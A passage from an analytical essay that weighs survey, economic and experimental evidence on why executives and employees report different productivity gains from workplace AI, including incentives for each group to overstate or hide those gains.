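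Ma also argues that negative feelings among staff lower productivity, partly because layoffs make people fear for their jobs. The study can't establish this, because people at a company that is doing well tend to like their employer, their colleagues and probably the software. A struggling company is also more likely both to lay people off and to have low productivity. Executives' tone may fail to predict anything because nearly all of them are optimistic, so it varies little. Employees are also not reliable judges of AI's effects on their own work, as the programmers in METR's first trial showed.

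The strongest evidence that employees miss part of the gains is an analysis by Morgan Stanley. Fortune (2026) reports that the 25% of industries most exposed to AI contributed 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points of growth in American output per employee in the four quarters to the end of 2025. The article adds that the workers responsible "have no idea". An employee could well miss a gain that comes from her company redesigning a process or leaving vacancies unfilled.

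But 1.7 out of 2.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the economy those industries make up. Exposure also measures how well AI suits an industry's work, not how much the industry uses it. The most exposed industries presumably include software and finance, where output per employee was already growing quickly before chatbots existed. If AI were behind the growth, the companies that use it most should be outperforming the others, but *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found no consistent sign that they are. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) cites figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that show flat revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

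Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected their firm's productivity so far, even though executives supposedly see the full picture. They do know their own plans better than employees do, such as which posts they intend to leave empty, so Bloom's preference for the executives is reasonable on future staff numbers. But they have no special knowledge of how long a claims clerk takes to write a letter, and the gap in reported hours is mostly about tasks like that.

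Distance from the work may make leaders worse at judging their companies, which would fit the wider gap at larger organisations in Asana's Australian survey. Keum and Wang cite a BCG survey in which 76% of executives believed their employees were enthusiastic about AI, while 31% of employees said they were. Like Multiverse's comparison, these figures can't show how wrong the executives were, but the gap is at least a warning sign that they may misjudge their employees.

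### What each side has reason to say

Many chief executives have staked their reputations on AI, and one who has bought 10,000 licences and told shareholders about them has little to gain by saying that AI saves no time. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* cites a BCG survey of 604 chief executives, half of whom believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right. Peck quotes the head of a recruitment firm who has seen some companies replace 20% to 30% of their top executives for failing to lead the change, though he may be citing extreme cases, since recruiters earn money when companies replace executives.

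This pressure could explain why executives praise AI on earnings calls but report almost no effect to the central banks. It explains Section's survey less well, because executives' answers there were presumably just as anonymous. But people sometimes come to believe what they have said in public, so an executive who has promised results may sincerely remember when AI saved time and forget when it wasted time. No study has measured how often this happens.

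Employees may understate their gains. Axios' *Here's who's leading AI adoption in the workplace* reports that 18% of American employees told Gallup in February 2026 that technology was very or somewhat likely to replace their job within five years, rising to 23% at organisations that had adopted AI. Employees who expect this have a reason to keep quiet about finishing early. Employers may also raise targets when they learn that work takes less time. According to Lagonsin, 38% of the respondents who benefited most from AI in Glean's survey played down its help to their manager, and 36% hid how much it helped them.

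Employees' views of AI have become more negative. Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* reports that 81% of Glassdoor reviews mentioning AI were positive in 2019, compared with 43% in 2026. But the reviewers who mentioned AI in 2019 were probably mostly engineers who liked working on it, so part of the drop may reflect a change in who mentions AI.

Section's surveys show how easily employees' anxiety about AI can be overstated. In autumn 2025, 68% of individual contributors said they were anxious or overwhelmed about AI and 32% said they were excited. In June 2026, 22% were anxious or overwhelmed and 30% were excited. The 2025 figures add up to 100%, so Section apparently offered no neutral answer that year, and many of the 68% probably had no strong feelings. In both surveys, individual contributors were more than two and a half times as likely as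 executives to choose the anxious answer.

The best evidence that fear changes what people say about AI's benefits comes from an experiment in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). Merritt, Dominski and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain through Prolific and randomly assigned them to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research on AI replacing workers, another summarised research on AI raising productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

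Managers who watched a video about lost jobs were less willing to adopt or recommend AI than managers who watched a neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Two-thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. About half of the explained effect came from seeing fewer benefits in AI and half from seeing more risks. The video didn't cover how well AI worked in their own teams, so the threat alone seems to have made the benefits look smaller. A video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because more than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI.

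Merritt and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after a video, among managers who are paid to take surveys. Staff who live with the threat every day might react more strongly, or might have got used to it. But the experiment shows that two people with the same experience of AI can rate it differently because one is worried about jobs. That worry is more common at the bottom of a company than at the top.

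A rough calculation limits how much of the gap could come from employees hiding time savings out of fear for their jobs. In BCG's survey, 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline employees who use AI regularly report saving at least a day a week. Suppose that 23% of the frontline employees fear for their jobs, that they save a day as often as everyone else, and, as an extreme case, that none of them admits it even in an anonymous survey. The true frontline share would then be 0.42/0.77, or about 55%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to between five and six. If a third of the fearful employees hid their savings, the true share would be about 45%, and fear would explain only three or four of the 18 points.
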